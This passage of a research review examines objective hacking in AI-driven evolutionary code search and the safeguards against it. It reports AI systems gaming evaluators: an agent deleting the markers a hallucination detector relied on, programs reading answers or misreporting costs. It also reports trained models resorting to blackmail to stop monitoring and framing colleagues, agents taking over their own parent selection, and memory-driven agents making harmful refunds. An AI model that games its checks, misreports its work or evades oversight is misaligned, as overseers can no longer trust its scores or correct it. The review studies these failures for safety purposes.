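The theory that Bertran and colleagues use helps explain why luck and hacking respond differently to the budget. If M fixed candidates are all scored on a test of n random examples, then with 95% confidence, no candidate's measured accuracy differs from its true accuracy by more than √(ln(40M)/(2n)). With 5,000 examples, this limit is 2.8 percentage points for 80 candidates and 4.3 points for two million. Increasing the budget 25,000-fold raises the limit on luck by only about half.

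In a real search, later candidates depend on earlier scores, so the calculation has to include every sequence of feedback the search could have received. For 50 submissions, seven of which beat the previous best, and feedback that shows only whether each one did, the limit is 4.7 points. This limit applies only if the score genuinely measures performance on random examples. A program that reads the answers can exceed the limit by any amount, and the chance of finding such a program grows almost in proportion to the budget while that chance is small.

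### Why the published cases give no overall rate

Calculating a rate of hacking requires both the number of hacks found and the number of candidates checked, but most reports give only examples. Kramár and colleagues call surprising failures common in their AlphaEvolve work but do not count them. The Cloudcast study that found the function-inspecting program relied on manual inspection and then removed every program that scored above 0.015. The cutoff removes high-scoring hacks but does not show how many lower-scoring programs used the same trick.

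Even a complete count depends on what researchers treat as one hack. The 69 programs with the same transaction exploit could count as 69 hacks or as one discovery with many descendants. Counting every program shows how much of the archive consists of hacks, while counting discoveries is closer to the h in the formula. Checking only winners measures the chance that a user receives a hack. A language model produced the Vesper counts by inspecting each candidate's code, so they also include any mistakes it made.

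Hacking rates from one proposer may not apply to another. When the researchers repeated the transaction task from the token comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winners they checked placed every transaction. Three of GPT-5-mini's 120 winners had failed to do so, a difference that could be due to chance. However, Gemini produced three Cloudcast winners that misreported their costs.

The most useful experiment would run the same proposer and evaluator with several budgets and check every winner and a random sample of candidates. It would also count the candidates from abandoned runs. If a hack occurs once in 10,000 candidates, researchers would need to sample about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

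## Which safeguards have been tried, and how well do they work?

Exact checking is the strongest safeguard against objective hacking, but it works only when a computer can test the goal itself. When the score is a proxy for the goal, researchers restrict what candidates can change, hold back tests, repeat measurements and review code. All of these have let some hacks or lucky results through, so researchers also repair the evaluator and run the search again.

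### Exact checks and proofs

The cap set problem is a simple example of exact checking. A set of 512 strings contains 130,816 pairs, and each pair forms a forbidden triple with only one other string. A computer can search the set for all of those strings almost instantly, and because it compares whole digits, there is no rounding error to exploit. A false cap set could pass only if the checker had a bug or the program interfered with the checker.

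In problems with continuous quantities, an evaluator that allows small numerical errors needs a proof that an exact solution exists nearby. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a fixed number of spheres and added up a penalty for each overlapping pair. A perfect arrangement has a penalty of zero, but rounding often prevents a computer from reaching it. A penalty below about 10^−20 was small enough for them to prove that an exact arrangement existed. With this method, AlphaEvolve raised the record in 11 dimensions from 592 spheres to 593. The first evaluator for the Erdős polygon problem also allowed a tiny error, but without such a proof, and the search exploited that allowance.

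An evaluator can also count every uncertainty against the candidate, as those for the sofa and triangle problems eventually did. Another safeguard is to measure the same quantity with two different methods. In a problem about overlapping triangles, Georgiev and colleagues computed the total area with a geometry library and checked it by sampling many points. Two such methods are unlikely to share a numerical flaw, but both would repeat a mistake in the problem's definition.

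None of this establishes that a rule holds in infinitely many cases. That requires a proof, which Georgiev and colleagues obtained for a problem about Kakeya sets. The problem uses a three-dimensional grid with p points along each side, where p is a prime number and lines that leave one side re-enter at the opposite one. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. AlphaEvolve wrote programs that build such sets, and the evaluator averaged each program's scores over many large primes. A program could still have failed on primes that were not tested.

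The researchers therefore passed the constructions to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which derived formulas for their sizes along with proofs. One construction, for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, has

size = p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

For p = 5, the formula gives 53 of the grid's 125 points, and listing the set's points gives the same number. The researchers compared the two counts in this way for several primes. In one case they also had another system, AlphaProof, translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

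The full pipeline worked only in three dimensions. In four, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula to compare with computed sizes, so the researchers checked the proof by hand, as they did in five dimensions.

A Lean proof guarantees that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem. Nobody has a formal statement of what makes an AI agent a useful programmer. SWE-bench determines exactly whether a patch passes its tests, and the DGM's hallucination detector searched for its markers exactly as written, but both measure only a proxy for the intended goal.

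### Limits on what the search can change and see

Most AlphaEvolve experiments lock the evaluator and let the search edit only part of the program. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) describes an especially strict version of this safeguard. The project concerned singularities, points where a shape defined by equations has a sharp tip or crosses itself. Mathematicians try to remove them by repeated transformations called blow-ups. To prove that the process ends, they look for a ranking function, a value that keeps falling as the process continues.

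Bérczi kept the simulator, the choice of blow-ups, the test cases and the scoring fixed. AlphaEvolve could edit only the ranking function, which received up to 26 numbers describing the current singularity. The first few runs still produced functions that cheated, because some inputs changed with time, such as the number of components that earlier blow-ups had added. A function can use such a number as a step counter and return a lower value at each step, whatever happens to the singularity.

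Bérczi responded by restricting the inputs and running each function twice on the same input to check that the outputs matched. The repeated run can catch functions that use random numbers or hidden memory, but not one that reads a step counter from its input, because the counter is the same both times. The final function still uses the total weight of the added components, which can grow during the process, so the inputs may still contain some of the signal that the early functions exploited. Bérczi has a mathematical reason for including this weight, since established methods also track these components.

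Locking the evaluator prevents tampering, but the search can still exploit whatever the evaluator supplies or measures. Locking more code also rules out any real improvements that require changing that code.

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM's agents in sandboxes with time limits and limited network access. This protected the host computer but not the score, because node 114 bypassed the hallucination check through an ordinary edit to its own code. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future systems could include a part that agents cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. For the hallucination test, a smaller change might have been enough, such as having software outside the agent record its tool calls.

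Hiding the checking functions made hacks less frequent in the DGM, but the hack in node 114 appeared while they were hidden. Selection can favour a hack even if the proposer has no information about why it raises the score. A candidate may also be able to access code at run time that was left out of the proposer's prompt, as with the Cloudcast program that searched memory for evaluation functions. Running the evaluator as a separate process and passing it only plain data would prevent this access.

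Restricting information can also help programs generalize. Georgiev and colleagues wanted programs that worked for problems of any size, so they showed AlphaEvolve its best earlier solutions only for small sizes. The resulting programs generalized better than those it produced with more data.

### Held-out and transfer tests

A held-out test can reveal that a program works only on the cases that determined its score. The DGM's best SWE-bench agent kept its lead over the starting agent on Polyglot, which is evidence that it had not merely adapted to SWE-bench. It also kept its lead with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which shows that the improvement did not depend on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That second result is little evidence against overfitting, because the tasks came from the same benchmark. In a third test, Zhang and colleagues ran a search on Polyglot's Python tasks alone. The agent it produced performed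 about as well on other programming languages as one from a search that had used all the languages.

None of these tests would have exposed node 114, because its edit to the log probably had little effect on its ability to program. Exposing it would have required a second way of measuring hallucination.

Researchers can also remove information that would encourage overfitting. In FunSearch's experiments on packing items into bins, they barred heuristics that used the number of bins, because such heuristics could be tuned to problems of one size.

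*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) measured how well held-out tests detect hacks by coding agents. The agents were not part of an evolutionary search, but they had similar opportunities to cheat because they could read and edit the files that tested their work. The researchers held out 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten.

On 145 clearly specified problems, three commercial agents produced nine solutions that passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. Judging by the published percentages, two of these were hacks, three were shortcuts that solved only some cases, and four were honest attempts. Three more shortcuts passed both the visible and held-out tests because the tests covered too little. Failing a held-out test is therefore a good reason to read a program, but it does not prove that the program is a hack.

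Researchers bias a held-out score upward when they use it to choose which program to keep, even if no program had access to the test. Suppose they run five searches, test the winning agent from each on 60 held-out tasks and publish the best score. If all five agents have a 50% chance of solving each task, the published score will be about 7.5 percentage points too high on average.

Bérczi's project shows how this can happen for good reasons. AlphaEvolve found a ranking function that worked on all 71 singularities in the benchmark. GPT-5.2 Pro then found a counterexample outside the benchmark. Bérczi added it, expanded the benchmark to 100 cases and restarted the search from the failed function. About four hours later, AlphaEvolve had a function that worked on all 100.

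The new function handled the case that had defeated the old one. But that case was now part of the score, so it could no longer provide independent evidence. Checking whether the new function fails elsewhere would require another search for counterexamples, and Bérczi only conjectures that the function is valid more widely. Researchers who want a final check need to either keep some tests unused until the end or create new ones for each round.

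### Repeated measurements

When scores are noisy, testing each candidate several times makes one less likely to win by luck. Kramár and colleagues did this in their search for probes by training each design with several random seeds.

Testing each candidate several times leaves less compute for new candidates, but it can still produce a better winner. Suppose a budget allows 10,000 tests, and that candidates' true quality and the random error in one test follow bell curves with the same spread. If the search tests 10,000 candidates once each, the winner's true quality will be about 2.7 standard deviations above average. If it tests 2,500 candidates four times each, the winner will be about 3.1 standard deviations above average. Testing a quarter as many candidates loses two bits of selection, but averaging four tests halves the random error in each candidate's score.

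The best number of repeats depends on how noisy the scores are, which researchers may not know in advance. Kramár and colleagues tried simulating a simplified search in which each program had a random improvement and a random measurement error. They used the simulation to judge whether to spend more compute on reducing noise.

Evaluating each program on more seeds does not protect against a hack that works every time. It can make the hack more likely to be selected, because legitimate programs are less likely to outscore it by luck.

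### Reviewing the code

The DGM's record of code changes lets researchers return to the version before an unwanted edit, but reviewing a whole archive is rarely practical in larger searches. According to Bäuerle and colleagues, AlphaEvolve can generate tens of thousands of programs in one run, many of them thousands of lines long.

The winner's lineage is often only a few steps long, so reading it alone takes much less work. But a reviewer also has to know how the evaluator works, or an edit like node 114's will look harmless.

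Some researchers use a language model as the reviewer. In Vesper, the system that uses coding agents as proposers, a second agent reads each candidate's code after the evaluator has scored it. If the reviewer decides that a candidate exploits the evaluator, the search cannot use that candidate as a parent. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* compares circle-packing runs with and without this reviewer. All runs had the same token budget, and the candidate counts are averages of two runs.

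| Proposer | Could look up earlier attempts | Candidates with reviewer | Candidates without | Best valid score with reviewer | Best valid score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 568 | 742 | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 338 | 452 | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 87 | 90 | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 101 | 110 | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

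The reviewer removed the absurd scores of over 10 billion, but it did not lead to better packings. With GPT-5.2-Codex, runs with a reviewer produced about a quarter fewer candidates, presumably because reviewing used up tokens. Runs without a reviewer did at least as well, even though the hacks stayed in the archive and the researchers discarded scores above 3 only when they picked the best result. The best valid programs in those runs may have come before the hacks or from islands that the hacks had not reached.

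Discarding high scores worked because valid packings score well below 3. Few tasks have such a clear ceiling, and even here a hack that scored 2.7 would have gone unnoticed. Nobody checked the reviewer's decisions against human labels, so its catch rate is unknown.

Two studies of coding agents measure detection, with different results. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) introduces TRACE, a set of 517 artificial records of agents at work, which humans verified and which are based on 54 categories of exploit. The best model, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, detected 45% of the hacks when it judged each record separately and 63% when it could compare several. Models had more trouble with hacks that depended on the meaning of the task than with those visible in the form of the code.

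The model judges tested by Gabor and colleagues did much better. On clearly specified problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. But the comparison included only about a dozen confirmed hacks, and the published rates imply that just four were on clearly specified problems. People also reviewed few of the solutions that no automatic method had flagged, so the judges may have missed hacks that were never counted. The hacks were probably also easier to recognize, because hard-coded answers stand out in a short program.

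TRACE is the better guide to subtle hacks, and its detection rates would give a large search limited protection. If a reviewer independently catches 63% of hacks, 37% still get through, so the search can evaluate 2.7 times as many candidates at the same risk of an undetected hack. The estimated rate for the transaction-scheduling task is one hack in 7,900 proposals. At that rate, a search would have an even chance of an undetected hack after about 15,000 proposals with the reviewer, compared with about 5,500 without one.

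The true benefit could be smaller, because the reviewer's mistakes are not independent. A hacked program that passes review can have many descendants with the same hack, and the reviewer will probably accept those too. Comparing programs may also become less useful as a hack spreads. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* finds that the ratio of honest to hacked records strongly affects detection. In an archive full of similar hacks, an honest program may look unusual.

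### Repairing the evaluator and starting again

Kramár and colleagues recommend planning for repairs from the beginning. They start with a small run, check measurements that the search did not optimize, and find out why these lag behind the score. They start a larger run only after this.

The cycle takes a lot of human work. The mathematicians in Bäuerle and colleagues' study created about 210 experiments each, or more than two a day, even though a test stage let them try an evaluator before starting a full run. Bérczi did about eleven runs, each lasting three hours to two days, and spent more time on the test cases, inputs and scoring rules than on anything else.

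Repairing an evaluator between runs is itself a slower search, with evaluators as the candidates. A person proposes an evaluator, runs a search with it and keeps it if the results look right. That judgment is also a proxy. An impossible score leads the person to repair the evaluator, but a plausible false score may not, so the hacks that remain after several rounds are likely to be the ones that look most like real progress.

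Repairs can also change the goal. Bérczi's first benchmark covered singularities of many kinds, and the best function solved only 14 of its 84 cases. Bérczi then restricted the project to one kind. The scoring rule at first required the rank to fall at every step, but later required only a new low within every five steps. Both changes had good mathematical reasons, which Bérczi explains openly, but the perfect score on 100 cases is for a narrower problem than the one the project began with.

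Repairing an evaluator may also introduce new errors. One mathematician told Bäuerle and colleagues that the AlphaEvolve assistant, when asked to update one function, sometimes "destroys the rest of the evaluation code". Others struggled to remember how their many experiments differed. Keeping every version of the evaluator, and rescoring old hacks and known good solutions after each repair, would help catch such mistakes.

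Unlike most research groups, the participants in that study had no strict limits on computing. For the DGM on SWE-bench, finding and repairing four flaws, each after a full run, would require five runs, which would take ten weeks and cost about $110,000.

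## Is objective hacking a sign of intent or deception?

Objective hacking is not in itself evidence of intent, because the term describes a result that even random mutation can produce. **Scheming** does involve intent, since an AI schemes if it hides its aims in order to gain or keep power. To scheme, it needs an aim beyond the current score, some understanding of who oversees it, and a reason to mislead them.

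Objective hacking and deceptive intent can each occur without the other. The simulated creatures that evolved to fall over instead of walking hacked their objective but had no aims at all. A scheming agent might do every benchmark task honestly, because good scores would earn it trust and wider access. Whether a search turns up many hacks or none is therefore weak evidence about scheming.

A result can also be deceptive when nobody meant to deceive. Node 114, a DGM agent, stopped writing the log markers that a hallucination check relied on, so it got a perfect score whether or not it invented tool results. Anyone who trusted that score would have believed something unfounded. Sakana AI calls for work to stop the model from "attempting to cheat", a phrase that implies intent, although the definition of objective hacking does not.

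### Three readings of the marker removal

The edit may have been an innocent refactor, a reorganization of code that isn't meant to change what the code does. On this reading, o1 or Claude was tidying the logs, the markers disappeared along with the old format, and the search rewarded the result. Much of the edit fits this explanation. It removes nothing from the log except the markers, and it also stops the agent from logging empty responses, which has no obvious bearing on the score. The comment in the code gives an ordinary programming reason, and the agent that wrote the edit could not read the checking functions. Changes to logging were also normal in this run, since the lineage of node 96, the partial but genuine fix, began with them. It would not be surprising if one of 150 agents happened to drop the markers.

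The main evidence against this reading is the explicit instruction not to change the markers. The comment is further evidence because it describes the new format as a replacement for text markers, so the model that wrote it had not overlooked them. Still, a model can lose track of an instruction in a long prompt or interpret it too narrowly.

One of the models may have inferred from the instruction that a detector searched for the markers, and that without them it would find nothing and the score would rise. Hacks were more frequent when the checking functions were visible, which suggests that these models could use knowledge of a check. But for node 114, the coding agent had only the instruction as evidence of a check.

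Even this would not be scheming, because the model would have pursued the score that the search was set up to raise, though by a forbidden method. But the comment would then look worse, because it would give tidiness as the reason for an edit made for another purpose.

A model with a *persistent disposition to cheat* would tend to cheat wherever it saw an opening, in this run and elsewhere. Because the weights were frozen, the disposition would have to come from the earlier training of o1 or Claude. One documented edit is not enough to establish it. The same models produced node 96 in the same run, and the researchers found nothing similar to the edit when they inspected the main runs. A strong disposition should have left more traces, although a weak one might not have.

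The published evidence cannot separate carelessness from calculation, and it gives little support to a standing disposition. Fuller records could narrow this down.

| Record | Innocent refactor | Aimed at the score | Persistent disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1's request for the change | Asks for cleaner logs | Mentions the markers or the check | Many requests look for ways around checks |
| Claude's messages while editing | Discuss format only | Discuss detection or weigh the instruction | Similar messages appear on unrelated tasks |
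| Other edits to the same parent | Change logging in harmless ways too | Try other ways to defeat the check | Include hacks that gained nothing |
| Repeats with a different score | Drop the markers as often | Drop the markers less often | Exploit the new score instead |

The last row requires a new experiment. Researchers would give o1 and Claude the same parent many times, with the hallucination score as the goal in half the trials and an ordinary coding score in the other half. If about 10 edits in 100 dropped the markers under both scores, the choice of score would not be causing the edit. If 30 in 100 dropped them under the hallucination score and only 3 in 100 under the coding score, the choice of score probably would be causing it.

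Repeats are useful because a model's written reasoning may not match what it does. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained open models on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Some of the models worked towards a genuine solution in their reasoning but then submitted a hack. This happened more often when a training setting kept the model close to its original behaviour. A log in which Claude discussed only formatting would therefore be evidence for the innocent reading, but not proof of it.

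### The case for concern

A deceptive result may do the same harm to the user of a search whether or not a model intended it. In the hallucination run, selecting by score alone would have kept the agent that bypassed the detector and discarded the one that partly fixed the problem. The same could happen with any safety property that the evaluator measures indirectly.

Once an agent's code has no markers, its descendants can inherit the flaw and escape detection without disobeying the instruction to leave the markers alone. Each later edit may look harmless, so a reviewer would have to go back to the edit that removed the markers. Node 114 may have had no descendants, but a hack with a slightly lower score could have had many.

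Self-modifying agents may also gain access to the mechanisms that select or oversee them. In a side experiment in *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues let the newest agent's code choose the parents for the next round. Selection was random at first, but in every run the agents soon replaced it with rules that balanced high-scoring parents against rarely used ones, and some later added bonuses for diversity and recency.

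An agent with this power could favour its own descendants regardless of merit. The researchers report no sign of that. The evolved rules also did not clearly help or harm the search. Average test scores were 0.491 with them, 0.428 with random choice and 0.532 with the handwritten rule, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But a recency bonus favours new agents, presumably including the one whose code sets the bonus. Such a bonus is also a common way to encourage exploration, so a reader could not tell from the code alone why a model added it.

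Although evaluation stayed fixed in that experiment, Zhang and colleagues warn that open-ended systems could change faster than people can audit them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that large models can reason about how they are evaluated, and argues that hacking is therefore no longer just a collection of local bugs.

### The case against

The DGM case can be explained without a hidden aim. The edit to node 114 gave the agent no extra access, time or copies of itself, and its only known benefit was a higher score. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes such failures as a structural consequence of optimizing proxy objectives with capable models. If so, we should expect hacks even from systems with no goal beyond the score.

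Fixed weights also make it hard for an aim to develop during a search. Each call to the proposer starts from the same weights, and the model's only information about the run comes from its prompt and files. A plan that lasted many rounds would have to be in that text, unless the model produced it again on each call. Hyperagents kept notes between rounds, some with plans for later versions, but the published notes are about accuracy and acceptance rates.

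People can read such notes and the code itself. The published edit to node 114, for example, changed fewer than 30 lines. This reading gets harder as archives grow and agents edit their own records of edits, but it is still easier than looking for a disposition inside a model's weights.

The budgets were also small, at 80 to 150 agents per run, so a complicated strategy had little opportunity to develop over generations. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents from their experiments.

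Self-modification can add safeguards. One hyperagent wrote code to detect when its predictions had become lopsided. The code flagged a version that accepted 99% of research papers and was right only 49% of the time. After a correction, accuracy rose to 63%. Selection favored this check because fixing the problem raised the score, an advantage that a safeguard that lowered the score would not have.

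These arguments apply to the experiments so far, and some will weaken. Zhang and colleagues attribute the DGM's safety partly to the limitations of the models available at the time, and accept that scaled-up versions could be unsafe.

### Does learned hacking spread to other misbehaviour?

A hack can have wider effects when the model's weights change. In **emergent misalignment**, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. Several studies in 2026 tested whether learning to hack has this effect.

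In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could pass by exiting before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected outputs, and its prompt contained hints about these hacks. By the end of training, the models that learned to hack did so almost every time.

The models that learned to hack also behaved worse in other scenarios. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that would monitor it. In another, it could frame a colleague for a legal violation so that its own trading programme would expand. Misalignment rose as the models learned to hack, but not in runs where they did not learn to hack.

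The increase depended on how the training prompt presented the hacks. When the prompt described hacking as acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, the models still hacked but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to hack. Jose and Stastny then tried to teach models this view before reinforcement learning, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The models expressed this view when asked, even when challenged, yet reinforcement learning left them more misaligned than before. Their misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models without the documents. A model's stated view of hacking is therefore a poor predictor of how learning to hack will affect it.

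Golechha and colleagues found that open models consistently learned to hack but did not consistently become misaligned. Two runs of the same small Olmo model that differed only in random seed framed the colleague in 65% and 39% of trials. The larger GPT-OSS-120B became only slightly more misaligned in one setting, and its overall misalignment score fell in another.

Learned hacking can also generalize to other hacks and no further. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning models on some exploits and testing them on others. GPT-OSS models hacked more on the new exploits whether or not the prompt asked them to, while Qwen models did so only when asked. In *Countdown-Code*, two Qwen models hacked at a rate of nearly 100% during training with a prompt that pointed to the loophole, but almost stopped without that prompt.

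Good behaviour on ordinary tests may still be misleading. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for answers in a code template. In their experiments, models trained with inoculation prompting had a similar weakness and could misbehave when a prompt resembled the one from training, even if it had the opposite meaning.

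All five studies changed the model's weights, so their results may not carry over to code produced by evolutionary search. When the DGM rewarded node 114, Claude's weights did not change, so the reward could not have made Claude more willing to frame a colleague. Deleting the code edit removes the hack, whereas Ren and colleagues describe weight updates as a more stable way to consolidate what a system has learned.

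The studies do apply to a proposer's training before the search. A model with a conditional tendency to misbehave might pass a test in ordinary conversation, then misbehave when triggered by a search prompt full of code, tests and scores. The studies also apply directly to TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve, which train the proposer during the search. A hack that earned a high reward during that training could change the model as well as the archive.

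### Self-evolving agents can become less safe with fixed weights

Agents can also lose safe behaviour without any retraining. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that improve themselves through their model, memory, tools or workflow. Only the first route changes weights, and safety declined in every model the study trained on its own generated data. Changes to memory, tools or workflow are closer to evolutionary search over code.

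The workflow experiment is the closest. A system called AFlow spent 20 rounds searching for a better way to organize calls to a fixed Qwen model on programming problems. The researchers then tested the winning workflow on requests for harmful code. In the memory experiment, a coding agent spent three rounds solving software problems and summarizing what had worked, then received those summaries with harmful requests. The last column of the table shows the results after the researchers added a short caution to the prompt.

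| Change | Measure | Before | After | With caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Attacks that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Attacks that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The winning workflow looked harmless. It generated three solutions and combined them in a step that tended to favour the most detailed one. In one example, this step selected a program that actually communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a simulation of doing so.

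If the final step picks an answer whenever at least one draft contains one, the agent refuses only when every draft is a refusal. With three drafts that each have an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, this happens 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time, close to the observed 5.6%. Drafts for the same request are not independent, so the match may be partly a coincidence. But a workflow that improves programming scores can weaken refusals simply because the programming score does not measure them.

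Memory led to something closer to objective hacking. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. It did this without being trained to and without needing a hidden aim.

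In a separate test with 40 handwritten cases, leading models often repeated actions that had earned good ratings according to their memories, even when these actions harmed the user or the business. Without the memories, none of the models did so. The harmful tendency therefore depended on text that a developer could inspect or delete. Telling the agents to treat memories as references rather than rules lowered the average rate of unsafe actions from 71.8% to 51.4%.

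The tool results are less informative about selection. Across eight models, agents that made a tool for one task and reused it on a riskier one behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. This happened because the tools had flaws or the agents applied them without the needed checks, and language models make such mistakes without any self-improvement. But reuse gives one mistake many chances to cause harm, as inheritance does in an archive.
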